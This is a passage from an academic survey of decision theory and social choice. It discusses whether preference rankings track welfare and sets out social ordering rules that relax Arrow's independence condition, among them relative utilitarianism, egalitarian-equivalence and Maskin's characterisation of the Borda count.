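The third step is the claim about standing, and the fifth is the claim about information. The argument also relies on the claim about reasons, because a ranking that is not based on how good the alternatives are for the person may be a poor guide to welfare.

### Luce and Raiffa's warning

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), for many years the standard introduction to game theory, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa explained that if someone prefers A to B, we give A the higher utility because she prefers it. They warned against then saying that she prefers A because its utility is higher.

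Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, examines how the game theorist Ken Binmore applies the same point to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk without knowing what the other will do. Adam's payoffs are as follows, and Eve's are the mirror image:

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3 | 1 |
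| Adam plays Hawk | 4 | 2 |

According to Binmore, we assign Adam a payoff of 4 for Hawk and 3 for Dove when Eve plays Dove because we know that he would choose Hawk if he were sure she was playing Dove. The higher payoff records that choice, so it cannot be his reason for it. Binmore calls the view that it is his reason the "causal utility fallacy". Lehtinen agrees that utility in this sense gives nobody a reason to choose anything, but denies that choices within the game could define the payoffs, since the players never choose directly among all four outcomes. He thinks the payoffs represent preferences that the players already have.

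The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the same point about ordinal utility in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. If Jill prefers a banana to an apple and so gives the banana a higher number, that number records her preference but cannot explain it.

Luce and Raiffa were therefore right about utility as a label for a place in a ranking. But Jill might prefer the banana because apples upset her stomach, which is a fact about what is good for her and was true before she assigned any numbers. The claim that she prefers the banana because it would be better for her may be mistaken, but it is not circular. Luce and Raiffa's warning does not refute the argument if "utility" means welfare, but it does show that a utility function cannot supply the missing reason for her preference.

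### What a utility function reveals about a person

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but his also derives a person's degrees of belief, as well as their utilities, from their preferences. Such *representation theorems* gave some philosophers hope of explaining both what utilities are and why a rational person should maximise expected utility.

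Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems neither tell us what a person's degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule that she should maximise expected utility. They observe that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Likewise, we may be able to represent someone as maximising expected utility when her actual beliefs and desires are quite different from those in the representation.

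In their example, Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes a certain plan would endanger her. Yet he still prefers, and carries out, a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he wants.

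Such a Holmes is impossible if wanting something just is being disposed to prefer it, but that is an extra assumption, which the theorem does not prove. If it is an empirical claim about people, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one, and people often give in to temptations they know are bad for them. If it is true only by definition, we learn nothing from it about the beliefs and desires people actually have. The theorem then cannot justify maximising expected utility either, since Holmes satisfies its axioms while acting against everything he wants.

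There is still a good reason to connect utility with choice. The textbook chapter *Preference* gives the example of someone who gets up out of a sense of duty. It would be hard to make sense of saying he had a stronger desire to stay in bed, unless we could say what else got him up. Choices are thus evidence of how strong people's motives are, but a strong motive to get up does not show that getting up was good for him.

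Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out which preferences a rational person ought to have. The usual approach starts from a person's preferences and defines her utilities as whatever numbers fit them. If utilities are defined this way, "maximise expected utility" is advice that nobody could fail to follow, because preferences that did not fit the numbers would only show that the numbers were not her utilities.

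He starts with clear cases in which one act is better than another and extends them by adding cases of indifference. Suppose a fair coin decides the utility of three acts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 3 | 1 |
| Act B | 2 | 0 |
| Act C | 0 | 2 |

Suppose option A is better than option B however a fair coin lands, and C is B with the outcomes for heads and tails swapped. If it makes no difference which equally likely side brings which outcome, B and C are equally good. One ought therefore to prefer A to C, even though C is better if the coin lands tails. Easwaran can prove that preferences built up in this way are consistent, whereas the usual approach assumes consistency. He does not claim to have refuted that approach, but he shows that a theory of choice can start with utility and derive preferences from it. However, his utilities need not measure the person's own welfare,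 so this supports only part of the argument.

Ralph Wedgwood is more openly critical of preferences. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, he asks what authority they have over what we should do, given that we can sometimes resist them. He concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness rather than the expected value of a number that measures preference.

The same essay contains a caution for people who agree with him. If we defined preferring A as expecting more money from A, preferences would automatically be transitive, but we would have no use for a separate notion of utility, and rational people would no longer choose what they "prefer". To do so, they would have to pay any price for a ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on, because each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payment. If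 we defined a preference as a judgment about one's own welfare, people would likewise base their preferences on welfare by definition, and we would need another word for what voters and shoppers actually have.

Scholars still disagree about whether preferences are states of mind. Okasha (2016) thinks, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, that treating utilities as psychologically real works better for describing people, but that decision theory can be used to give advice only on the behavioural reading. Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading even for everyday psychological explanations in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*. On either reading, fitting numbers to a ranking does not show that society should take it into account.

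### Preferences as overall judgments

Hausman understands a preference as an overall comparative evaluation, so that to prefer x to y is to judge x better, taking into account everything one considers relevant. A preference in this sense is a state of mind that results from weighing reasons and depends on beliefs. For example, when a company settles a lawsuit, investors may change their minds about its shares even though they want money as much as before. Hausman argues that if economists treated preferences as simply given, they could not predict this change and would have to explain every choice by saying that the person preferred it.

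His account supports the idea that something lies behind a ranking, but it need not be the person's own welfare. A mother may prefer a job near her daughter's school because her daughter would be happier, even though she expects to be worse off herself. Her ranking is well founded, so the claim about reasons is false if it requires every good ranking to rest on the person's own welfare. The example does not refute the weaker claim that a ranking needs reasons of some kind.

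Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson also defended a more modest claim, that people's preferences are good evidence of their welfare when they are well informed and are judging what would benefit themselves. They denied that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off by definition. On this view, a planner can rely on people's rankings when these conditions hold and distrust them otherwise.

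### When people prefer what is worse for them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference. Yet in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) identifies as one principle of ordinalism the claim that an alternative is better for someone if and only if she prefers it. Three kinds of case count against this principle.

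#### False beliefs

A bad choice does not always reveal a bad preference, because the choice may rest on a false belief. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a bottle of petrol because he thinks it is gin. Drinking it would harm him, although his preference for gin over petrol is sensible. Hausman makes the general point that people can prefer x to y and still choose y because they falsely believe that x is not an option.

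Describing the alternatives more fully works for the bottle but is harder in politics. Suppose a voter ranks a tariff above free trade because she believes it will raise her wages, when in fact it will eliminate her job. She would rank the policies differently if she knew their outcomes, but the ballot lists only the policies. Anyone who counts her ranking because it tracks her welfare has to know what she believes, and the ranking does not include that.

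#### Adaptation to deprivation

In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster took the fable of the fox and the grapes as his model. The fox cannot reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. By his new ranking, keeping the grapes from him does not make him worse off.

Sen worried about people who learn to expect little. He cited a 1944 health survey from near Calcutta, taken soon after the worst of the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. The widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they had grown used to their condition.

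The fox's ranking has changed, but a widow who calls her health good may still rank treatment above no treatment. Her report understates how badly off she is. Suppose she reports a gain of 1 from an extra meal, and a well-fed man who is used to comfort reports a gain of 3. A planner who added up reported satisfaction would give him the meal. The claim about information therefore needs care, because numbers that do not measure welfare can mislead a planner more than rankings do.

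Even with full information, a preference that adapts may not settle what is better. Broome describes someone for whom comfort is addictive, so the more of it she has, the more she cares about it. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, she prefers her life to one with the amounts reversed, but if she had that other life, she would prefer it. Broome gives two formulas that fit these preferences and the way they change equally well. As measures of welfare, one rates the two lives as equal and the other rates the more exciting life higher. Her preferences do not determine which formula is right, so if one life is better for her, something else makes it so.

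#### Commitment

In 1977 Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. He calls it sympathy if another person's suffering upsets you, so that relieving it also makes you better off. He calls it commitment if the suffering doesn't upset you but you think it is wrong and would give something up to stop it. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

Sen illustrates the difference between choice and welfare with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when the first says the small one, the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. But if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, he would still have been better off with the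 large one. His complaint makes sense only if a person can choose something other than what is best for him.

Binmore wants game theorists to include such motives in the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma initially measure welfare, and Adam refuses to exploit Eve when she plays Dove. If we raise his payoff from 3 to 5 when both play Dove, we correctly predict that he plays Dove if he is sure that she will. But he would still be better off playing Hawk, so a planner who read the 5 as welfare would count his sacrifice as a benefit to him. Binmore's method is sound for predicting behaviour, but the example shows why we cannot use a function designed for prediction to measure welfare.

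Commitment refutes the strict claim about reasons more clearly than the other cases do, because a committed person need not be mistaken. It also casts doubt on the claim about standing. A rich woman who votes for a tax that will make her poorer is not trying to promote her own welfare, but few democrats would ignore her ballot for that reason.

### Harsanyi's informed preferences

Harsanyi wanted to correct such errors while keeping people's own preferences as the standard of what is good for them. In 1977 he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He proposed that social welfare depend only on people's true preferences.

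He also proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. His proposal would exclude the gloomy pedestrian's enjoyment of the motorcyclist's fall into the ditch and count only the motorcyclist's loss, so the accident would no longer look like an improvement.

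Correcting preferences for missing information resolves the petrol and tariff cases. It helps less with adaptation, because someone who has lowered her hopes to suit her circumstances may know all the facts about them. An observer must also judge what a person would want if she knew more. The resulting ranking is no longer the one she submitted, and two observers may disagree about it.

One explanation of why informed preferences deserve more weight is that they are a better guide to what is good for the person, which supports the claim about standing. Harsanyi's explanation is that they are what the person really wants, as the man with the bottle really wanted gin. That example fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Broome's comfort addict is a harder case for Harsanyi, because she may be fully informed in both lives and still prefer whichever life she has.

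Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences for a different reason. He thinks it is wrong to satisfy them, even when they track a person's welfare. A sadist, for example, may know exactly what he wants and be better off for getting it. So tracking welfare is not enough to make a preference count, and Harsanyi makes a moral judgment before he adds up the utilities.

It is hard to know where such exclusions should stop. In 1977 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preference about what other people should have. If a popular man's neighbours all want him to get a larger share, counting their wishes gives him extra weight because they like him. Harsanyi later accepted a similar restriction. The restriction prevents double counting, but it excludes a rich woman's wish for a more equal society, which seems a reasonable political opinion.

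### Could welfare be only an order?

Even if preferences count because of welfare, it does not follow that a social ordering must respond to amounts of welfare. Something that is only an order can still explain behaviour. Military rank explains who salutes whom, but it makes no sense to ask whether a captain outranks a lieutenant by more than a colonel outranks a major. Similarly, one life might have more welfare than another, but not by any definite amount.

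Some judgments of better and worse cannot be represented by real numbers. Easwaran imagines someone entering heaven who must choose how happy each of infinitely many days will be, with a whole number for each day. One plan is plausibly better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. Suppose we could give every plan a real number so that better plans got higher numbers. There is no best plan, so these numbers would have no maximum. From any such set of numbers, we can pick a list such that every number in the set is below something on the list. But we can devise a plan that beats every plan on that list by making day n happier than it is in any of the first n plans. Its number would have to be higher than every number on the list, which is a contradiction.

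Heaven is an unusual case, and a planner who deals with finite lives might still find that welfare comes in amounts. But the example shows that we cannot infer a numerical quantity just from the fact that some things are better than others.

One reply is that people do compare differences. Someone may be sure that her preference for hot chocolate over coffee is stronger than her preference for tea over herbal tea. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, explain how economists came to exclude such comparisons. They divide ordinalism into three claims:

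- Utility functions merely represent preferences.
- Preferences merely put options in order.
- Choices merely inform an observer about that order.

Economists often argue that utility must be ordinal because it only represents preferences. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this conclusion also requires the claim that preferences only rank options. If preferences also have strengths, a function can represent those strengths without measuring pleasure or anything else beyond preference.

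Pareto had noticed this possibility in 1909. He suggested that a consumer can tell whether moving from one basket of goods to another would satisfy him more than moving from a third to a fourth, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took them up in 1934, and two years later the mathematician Franz Alt gave conditions under which they produce a cardinal utility function. R. G. D. Allen objected that no act of choice could express these comparisons, so economists would have to rely on introspection or on asking people. Baccelli and Mongin find a third position in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes and cautiously defend it. On this view, choices can provide evidence about the strength of preferences as well as their order.

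If that position is right, the claim about information can still hold without any concept of welfare, because the information missing from rankings could be the strength of people's preferences. If welfare is only an order within each life, the argument from degrees of welfare fails, though welfare could still be what makes a ranking worth taking into account. The claim about information also holds if welfare is an order across different people's lives. In the kindergarten example, a planner who knew only that the dying child was worse off than all the others would have a reason to save her, and could not learn from the five rankings that she was worse off.

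### Reasons with no single quantity behind them

A person's reasons for a preference may not add up to a single quantity. Easwaran mentions someone who prefers life in the army in some ways and life in the priesthood in others, and who may find them too different to compare overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, further reflection sometimes uncovers a preference the person already had, sometimes she could settle the matter in more than one way, and sometimes she cannot settle it at all. In the last case she has no complete order, so she would have to invent one to satisfy an aggregation rule that requires it.

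Several reasons can also lead to a cycle. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose that the balls differ in attractiveness as follows, and that she cannot notice a difference of less than 2:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

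She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she notices only that box 1 has the better red ball. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Her preferences form a cycle, although all three totals are equal.

Cycles can arise even when people notice every difference. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner ranked first on one criterion (intelligence, looks or wealth), second on another and third on the remaining one, as in Condorcet's profile. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, as they would if they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

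Each of these students faced the aggregation problem alone, combining rankings by different criteria instead of rankings by different voters. One solution is to ask how much better one partner is than another on each criterion and how much each criterion matters. This seems to bring back a quantity, but the total may only summarise the student's judgment and need not measure anything that existed before she made it. Hausman's account of preferences as overall evaluations fits this interpretation well, since it requires people to weigh their reasons without requiring the reasons to share a unit.

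Of the three claims, the claim about reasons is weakened most, because a ranking can be justified even if no single quantity explains it. The claim about standing is unaffected if welfare has several parts, such as health, friendship and achievement. A planner may still need more than rankings, but the most useful addition could be a description of how each person fares in each respect, rather than a single utility number.

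### Autonomy and fair procedures

A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if she will probably die without it. Her doctors should respect the refusal even if they are convinced it is bad for her. On this view, her preference counts because the decision is hers to make, so the claim about standing does not explain in general why preferences matter.

A defender of that claim could answer that living by her faith is part of her welfare. This will sometimes be true, but if we say it about every considered refusal, "welfare" comes to mean whatever a person decides for herself, and the claim becomes true by definition. John Stuart Mill offered a better answer, that people usually know their own interests best and that letting others overrule them does more harm than good. This justifies a general policy of respecting refusals, but it explains less well why doctors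 who knew better would wrong this patient by overruling her.

Autonomy gives a person authority mainly over her own life, so it cannot explain why her vote should help determine other people's taxes. Many democrats appeal instead to fairness. They argue that citizens disagree about what to do but must live under a common decision, and that giving each of them an equal say treats nobody as inferior. On this view, a ballot counts because a citizen cast it, whether for her own benefit, for her neighbours' or out of principle, so the rich woman's vote for a higher tax raises no difficulty.

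The claim about information is also somewhat weaker here. If officials gave more weight to the ballots of people with more welfare at stake, some citizens would have more power than others, and someone would have to decide whose stakes were higher. But fairness doesn't require ballots to contain only rankings. Each voter could divide the same number of points among many issues, giving more to the ones that matter most to her. Everyone would still have an equal say, and the result would depend partly on how strongly people felt.

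This defence of bare rankings does not apply to Pearce's five children, because he is not holding an election and nobody thinks a five-year-old's right to a say is the main reason to care whether she lives. When a planner acts for people who cannot decide for themselves, the most plausible reason to consult their preferences is concern for their welfare.

Fairness does not avoid Arrow's theorem either. With three or more alternatives, citizens with equal votes can still produce Condorcet's cycle, and an equal say does not determine which alternative in the cycle should win. A democrat who refuses to compare people's welfare must therefore find some other way to rank the alternatives.

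## Social orderings without comparable utility, 1978 to 2026

Arrow's theorem assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires a rule to rank any two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Economists who drop or weaken IIA have built social orderings that respect unanimity, have no dictator and use only individual preference orders, without comparing people's welfare. Their rules are the best evidence against the claim that preference orders carry too little information for a social ordering.

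### Fractions of the whole stock

In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed one such rule for dividing goods. For each person, we find the fraction of the whole stock (say, 12 loaves and 12 bottles) that she would consider exactly as good as what she has. The rule ranks divisions by the smallest of these fractions, and a division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if everyone's fraction is the same.

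Ann would always trade one loaf for three bottles. Under division x she has all the bread and Ben has all the wine. Under y she has 8 loaves, and Ben has 4 loaves and all the wine. The whole stock is worth 48 bottles to Ann (36 for the bread and 12 for the wine), and her bread under x is worth 36, so her fraction is 3/4. Ben's fractions depend on whether he would trade a bottle for three loaves or, like Ann, a loaf for three bottles:

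| | Ann | Ben, if he prefers wine | Ben, if he prefers bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division x | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Division y | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

If Ben prefers wine, the smallest fraction is 3/4 under x and 1/2 under y, so society ranks x higher. If he prefers bread, it is 1/4 under x and 1/2 under y, so society ranks y higher. Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y in both cases, because each gets more that way. IIA would therefore require the same social ranking in both. Violating IIA seems right here, since whether Ann should have all the bread surely depends on whether Ben wants any.

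The rule respects unanimity because, if everyone prefers their share under x, every fraction is higher under x, including the smallest. The fact that everyone wants more of each good is not enough for the rule to escape Arrow's theorem. Adler, reviewing a book on fair allocation, notes that the impossibility extends to such economic settings if the ordering must also satisfy a strong independence condition.

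In *The Pazner-Schmeidler social ordering*, Fleurbaey (2005) derives the ordering from minimal equality requirements and limits on the information a rule may use. In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) compares it with a criterion based on market prices. He traces both to variants of one idea about fairness, that an allocation is better if everyone's share in it contains more of every good than the average share in another. The plain version of that idea can clash with unanimity. The average share under x is six of each good, so the idea favours giving Ann and a wine-loving Ben seven loaves and seven bottles each, but both prefer their shares under x. A rule that respects unanimity can therefore accept the idea only in a restricted form.

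The calculation does not measure satisfaction, so Ben's fractions would be the same if he enjoyed everything ten times as much. The usual defence of ignoring satisfaction is that people are responsible for how much of it they get from a fair share. In 1973 Arrow imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is miserable without old claret and plovers' eggs. A rule that equalised satisfaction would have to take from the first to supply the second. Rawls replied that citizens can be expected to adjust their aims to their fair share of resources.

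That argument is persuasive about someone who has cultivated a taste for claret, but less so about someone whose depression dulls every pleasure equally, and it hardly applies to five-year-olds. A planner could count health as one of the goods, and the rule would then take into account how much bread a sick person would give up to be well. But it would still miss any difference in satisfaction that doesn't affect how someone ranks bundles.

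The social ranking also depends on the choice of yardstick, which the two preference orders do not determine. The whole stock is a natural choice, but suppose we measure shares in equivalent bottles of wine instead. Ann then has 36 bottles under x and 24 under y, while Ben, who loves wine, has 12 under x and about 13.3 under y. The smaller of the two shares is now greater under y than under x, so the social ranking reverses although neither person's preferences have changed.

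### A common range from worst to best

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities on a scale from each person's worst alternative (0) to their best (1), needs no goods to divide. Here it is applied to three people with Condorcet's profile:

| | Utilities for x, y, z | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20, 18, 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 5, 10, 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
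| Cal | 200, 100, 300 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, but the sums rank y first, x second and z third. Cal's large numbers give him no extra influence, because the rescaling removes differences in units.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave the first axiomatic derivation of this rule in 1999, using several conditions, including a weakened form of IIA. Many economists had concluded from Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's work that social choice must compare people's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens wrote, in a passage Baccelli quotes, that their theorem "proves this conclusion false".

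The rule's result depends on which alternatives we list. Suppose we add w, which Ann dreads, Ben finds exactly as good as z, and Cal finds exactly as good as x. Ann's scale now has w at 0, z at 0.9, y at 0.99 and x at 1. The sums become 1.5 for x, 1.99 for y and 2.1 for z, so z moves from last place to first, even if nobody proposed w.

Peitler and Schlag weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In their version, an unavailable alternative cannot affect the ranking of the available ones if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over them. Ann finds w worse than every such lottery, so w may affect the ranking.

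Peitler and Schlag also identify a condition that Arrow assumed but did not list, that the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Sen had questioned this with the example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Peitler and Schlag prove that, given rationality, unanimity and equal treatment, relaxing either this condition or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in their way leads to relative utilitarianism. The scale from 0 to 1 covers every conceivable alternative if they relax IIA, but only the options on offer if they relax the unlisted condition.

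The two versions give different results for Pearce's kindergarten. If the scale covers only x and y, each of the first four children gives x a score of 1 and y a score of 0, the fifth does the reverse, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers the added alternatives in which one of the first four dies, y scores nearly 5 and x scores 4. The rule therefore saves the fifth child only if the planner includes these alternatives, which nobody has proposed.

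### Compromises between alternatives

Another way to meet Arrow's conditions is to let society mix the alternatives. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, keep IIA and unanimity but do not require transitive preferences. They assume that preferences are continuous and convex, so that, for instance, someone who prefers each of two outcomes to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third. For a suitable range of preferences, exactly one rule that treats people equally then satisfies Arrow's conditions.

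Their example has 100 delegates who must divide a budget between education, transport, health and the military. Four parties have made proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. One mixture is better than another if, when we draw a proposal from each, a randomly chosen delegate is more likely to prefer the first mixture's proposal. A mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C ties with each of those three proposals and beats D. It gives 25 per cent of the budget to education, about 27 to transport, 30 to health and about 18 to the military. Dropping D would not change the result.

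Brandl and Brandt thus show that a cycle need not prevent a reasonable choice when compromise is possible. But their rule does not produce a social ordering, since A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle. The rule also assumes that each delegate compares mixtures by the same method of random draws. The first 25 delegates must be indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D, even if they consider C almost as good as A. If people have vNM preferences, a rule that treats them equally can meet the conditions only when each person sorts the alternatives into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people put each alternative in the good class.

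### Pearce's rational observer

Arrow regarded IIA as a safeguard against meaningless comparisons. Pearce argues that a rational observer who cares about everyone has to violate it.

Pearce's observer first lists every possibility she can think of. Each one specifies what every alternative would be like for every person, and so determines how each person ranks the alternatives. Many possibilities lead to the same rankings. When she learns people's actual rankings, she discards the possibilities that do not fit them and ranks the alternatives based on the rest. Pearce assumes that she satisfies the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, shares any preference that everyone holds, and treats people alike.

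Under these assumptions, she has a complete and transitive ranking for every profile, and her rankings respect unanimity and have no dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that they violate IIA. The information that IIA excludes is always useful to such an observer, and Pearce restates the theorem as a warning: "If you insist on throwing away critical ordinal information, bad things will happen." The mathematician Donald Saari published a similar interpretation in 1995.

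Pearce also answers Arrow's example of the candidate who dies after the vote. He would keep the dead candidate's place in each voter's ranking, because it is still evidence of how that voter feels about the survivors.

The argument gets its force from Arrow's theorem, as Pearce says, and it doesn't identify which third alternatives reveal what. It also still requires judgments between people, because when Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y, the observer needs some view, in each possibility, about whose preference should prevail. Pearce does not assume that the observer regards their utilities as comparable, but the observer's own preferences settle the conflict anyway. Clifford Hildreth had already observed in 1953 that any rule without a dictator uses people's preferences to decide between them, so if we forbid all such decisions, no acceptable rule is left, and we do not need Arrow's theorem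 to prove it.

### Maskin's theorem

Sen doubted that finding an alternative between x and y on someone's ranking reveals much about the gap in how strongly the person prefers them, since a small gap might contain several alternatives and a large one none. Maskin shows that the inference is still sound on average if the observer has no prior reason to distinguish among the alternatives.

Suppose the three utility levels are 10, 7 and 0, and every way of assigning them to x, y and z is equally likely. The gap between x and y is 10 − 0 = 10 if z comes between them, 10 − 7 = 3 if z comes last, and 7 − 0 = 7 if z comes first. Whatever the three levels are, the gap is largest when z is in the middle, so the average gap over all the levels that the observer thinks possible is also largest then. She can infer nothing more, because whether the gap is larger when z comes first or last depends on the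 levels, which she does not know.

Maskin therefore weakens IIA just enough to permit this inference. Under his modified condition, society must rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person ranks them the same way, with the same number of alternatives between them, in both.

His main example shows what the change allows. For every 100 voters, the Borda count gives these totals, with 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places:

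| 45 voters | 55 voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

In the first row, x leads y by 245 to 210, although 55 voters prefer y. When the other 45 move z from the middle of their ranking to the bottom, x trails y by 245 to 255. No voter has changed their preference between x and y, so the Borda count breaks IIA. It satisfies the modified condition, because z no longer separates x from y on those 45 ballots.

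The best practical argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who cannot win but take first-place votes from someone who could. In an example Maskin adapts from the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump has the most first-place votes, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would have 60 per cent of the first-place votes, and plurality voting would rank him above Trump. Rubio is not between the other two on those ballots before or after the move, so under the modified condition the social ranking of Trump and Kasich must stay the same. The condition therefore rules out plurality voting, and runoffs for much the same reason.

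Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition for every profile and also meets these requirements:

- *Anonymity*: exchanging people's rankings makes no difference.
- *Neutrality*: relabelling the alternatives relabels the result in the same way. This is much weaker than the condition of the same name that Samuelson attacked.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the social ordering, and if voters who preferred y now prefer x, a tie between the two breaks in favour of x.
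- *Ranking consistency*: if separate groups each arrive at the same social ordering without ties, its top alternative also comes top when the groups combine.
- *Continuity*: if society ranks x at least as high as y in a series of profiles that approach some limit, it does so at the limit too.

The proof relies on Condorcet's profile, in which a third of the voters rank the options x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. If society ranked x above y, neutrality and anonymity would also put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. Ranking y above x fails in the same way, so x and y must tie.

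The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y both place x directly above y, so under the modified condition voters can switch between them without affecting the tie. This means x and y tie whenever two thirds of the voters put x one place above y and the other third put y two places above x. If the share on x's side grows, positive responsiveness puts x ahead. Each voter with a two-place preference therefore offsets two voters with a one-place preference, as in the Borda count. Maskin did not assume this two-to-one weighting between people, which follows from treating voters and alternatives equally.

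To cover all profiles with three alternatives, Maskin splits any profile in which x and y have equal Borda scores into simpler profiles whose symmetry forces a tie between x and y. He recombines these using ranking consistency and continuity, and a further argument extends the result to more than three alternatives. He assumes that the population is continuous, so a group can make up any share of the voters, and that no individual ranks two alternatives equally.

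None of the conditions is redundant. Without anonymity, a rule could count some voters' points double, and without neutrality, it could give one alternative a bonus. A rule that always declares a tie violates only positive responsiveness.

Maskin's case for letting z count depends on the observer's ignorance. He answers the objection that real alternatives differ by arguing that a society chooses its rule before it knows which alternatives will come up. This is a good reason for someone writing a constitution, but a weaker one for a planner who already knows that y will save a child's life.

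#### How much ranking consistency contributes

Maskin calls ranking consistency mild because nearly every voting rule in use satisfies it. Without it, though, the Borda count is not the only rule that satisfies his other conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a different three-candidate rule that satisfies them as well as unanimity.

The rule sorts ballots into two groups. One contains the ranking ABC and the two rankings formed by repeatedly moving the top candidate to the bottom, BCA and CAB. The other contains ACB, BAC and CBA. The rule counts Borda points within each group, multiplies each group's points by 2 plus that group's share of the vote, and adds the results. The larger group's points therefore count for slightly more.

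In Gendler's example, 19 of 31 voters rank A one place above B, 4 rank B one place above A, and 8 rank B two places above A. The Borda count puts B ahead by one point, because A's supporters give it a lead of 19 and B's give it a lead of 4 + 16 = 20. Gendler's rule puts the 19 and the 8 voters in one group, where A leads by 3, and the other 4 in a second group, where B leads by 4. The rule multiplies the first lead by about 2.87 and the second by about 2.13, so A wins by about 8.6 to 8.5.

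Gendler calls this way of combining the groups pathological, and it is hard to see why anyone would adopt it. If the ballots contain only the rankings in Condorcet's profile, the rule agrees with the Borda count, as Maskin's argument requires. The example weakens the case for the Borda count in particular, but it is further evidence against the claim about information, because it adds another social ordering that uses rankings alone.

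### Do these rules compare people after all?

By the early 2000s, most theorists had concluded that Arrow's theorem leaves a choice between comparing people's utilities and relaxing independence. Baccelli argues that relaxing independence works only because it allows other comparisons between people. The Borda count compares how many alternatives each person ranks below a given one. Relative utilitarianism compares how high an alternative lies in each person's own range. Pazner and Schmeidler's rule compares fractions of a stock of goods. Arrow had come close to this view by 1967, when he wrote that irrelevant alternatives may permit "empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

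Baccelli supports the claim with a general argument. If a rule converts each person's ranking into Borda points but cannot compare one person's points with another's, the points for x and y show only which of the two each person prefers. IIA then holds again, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator. The same reasoning applies to the scale from 0 to 1 and to any similar conversion. A rule that escapes the theorem in this way must therefore treat some amount on Ann's scale as matching some amount on Ben's.

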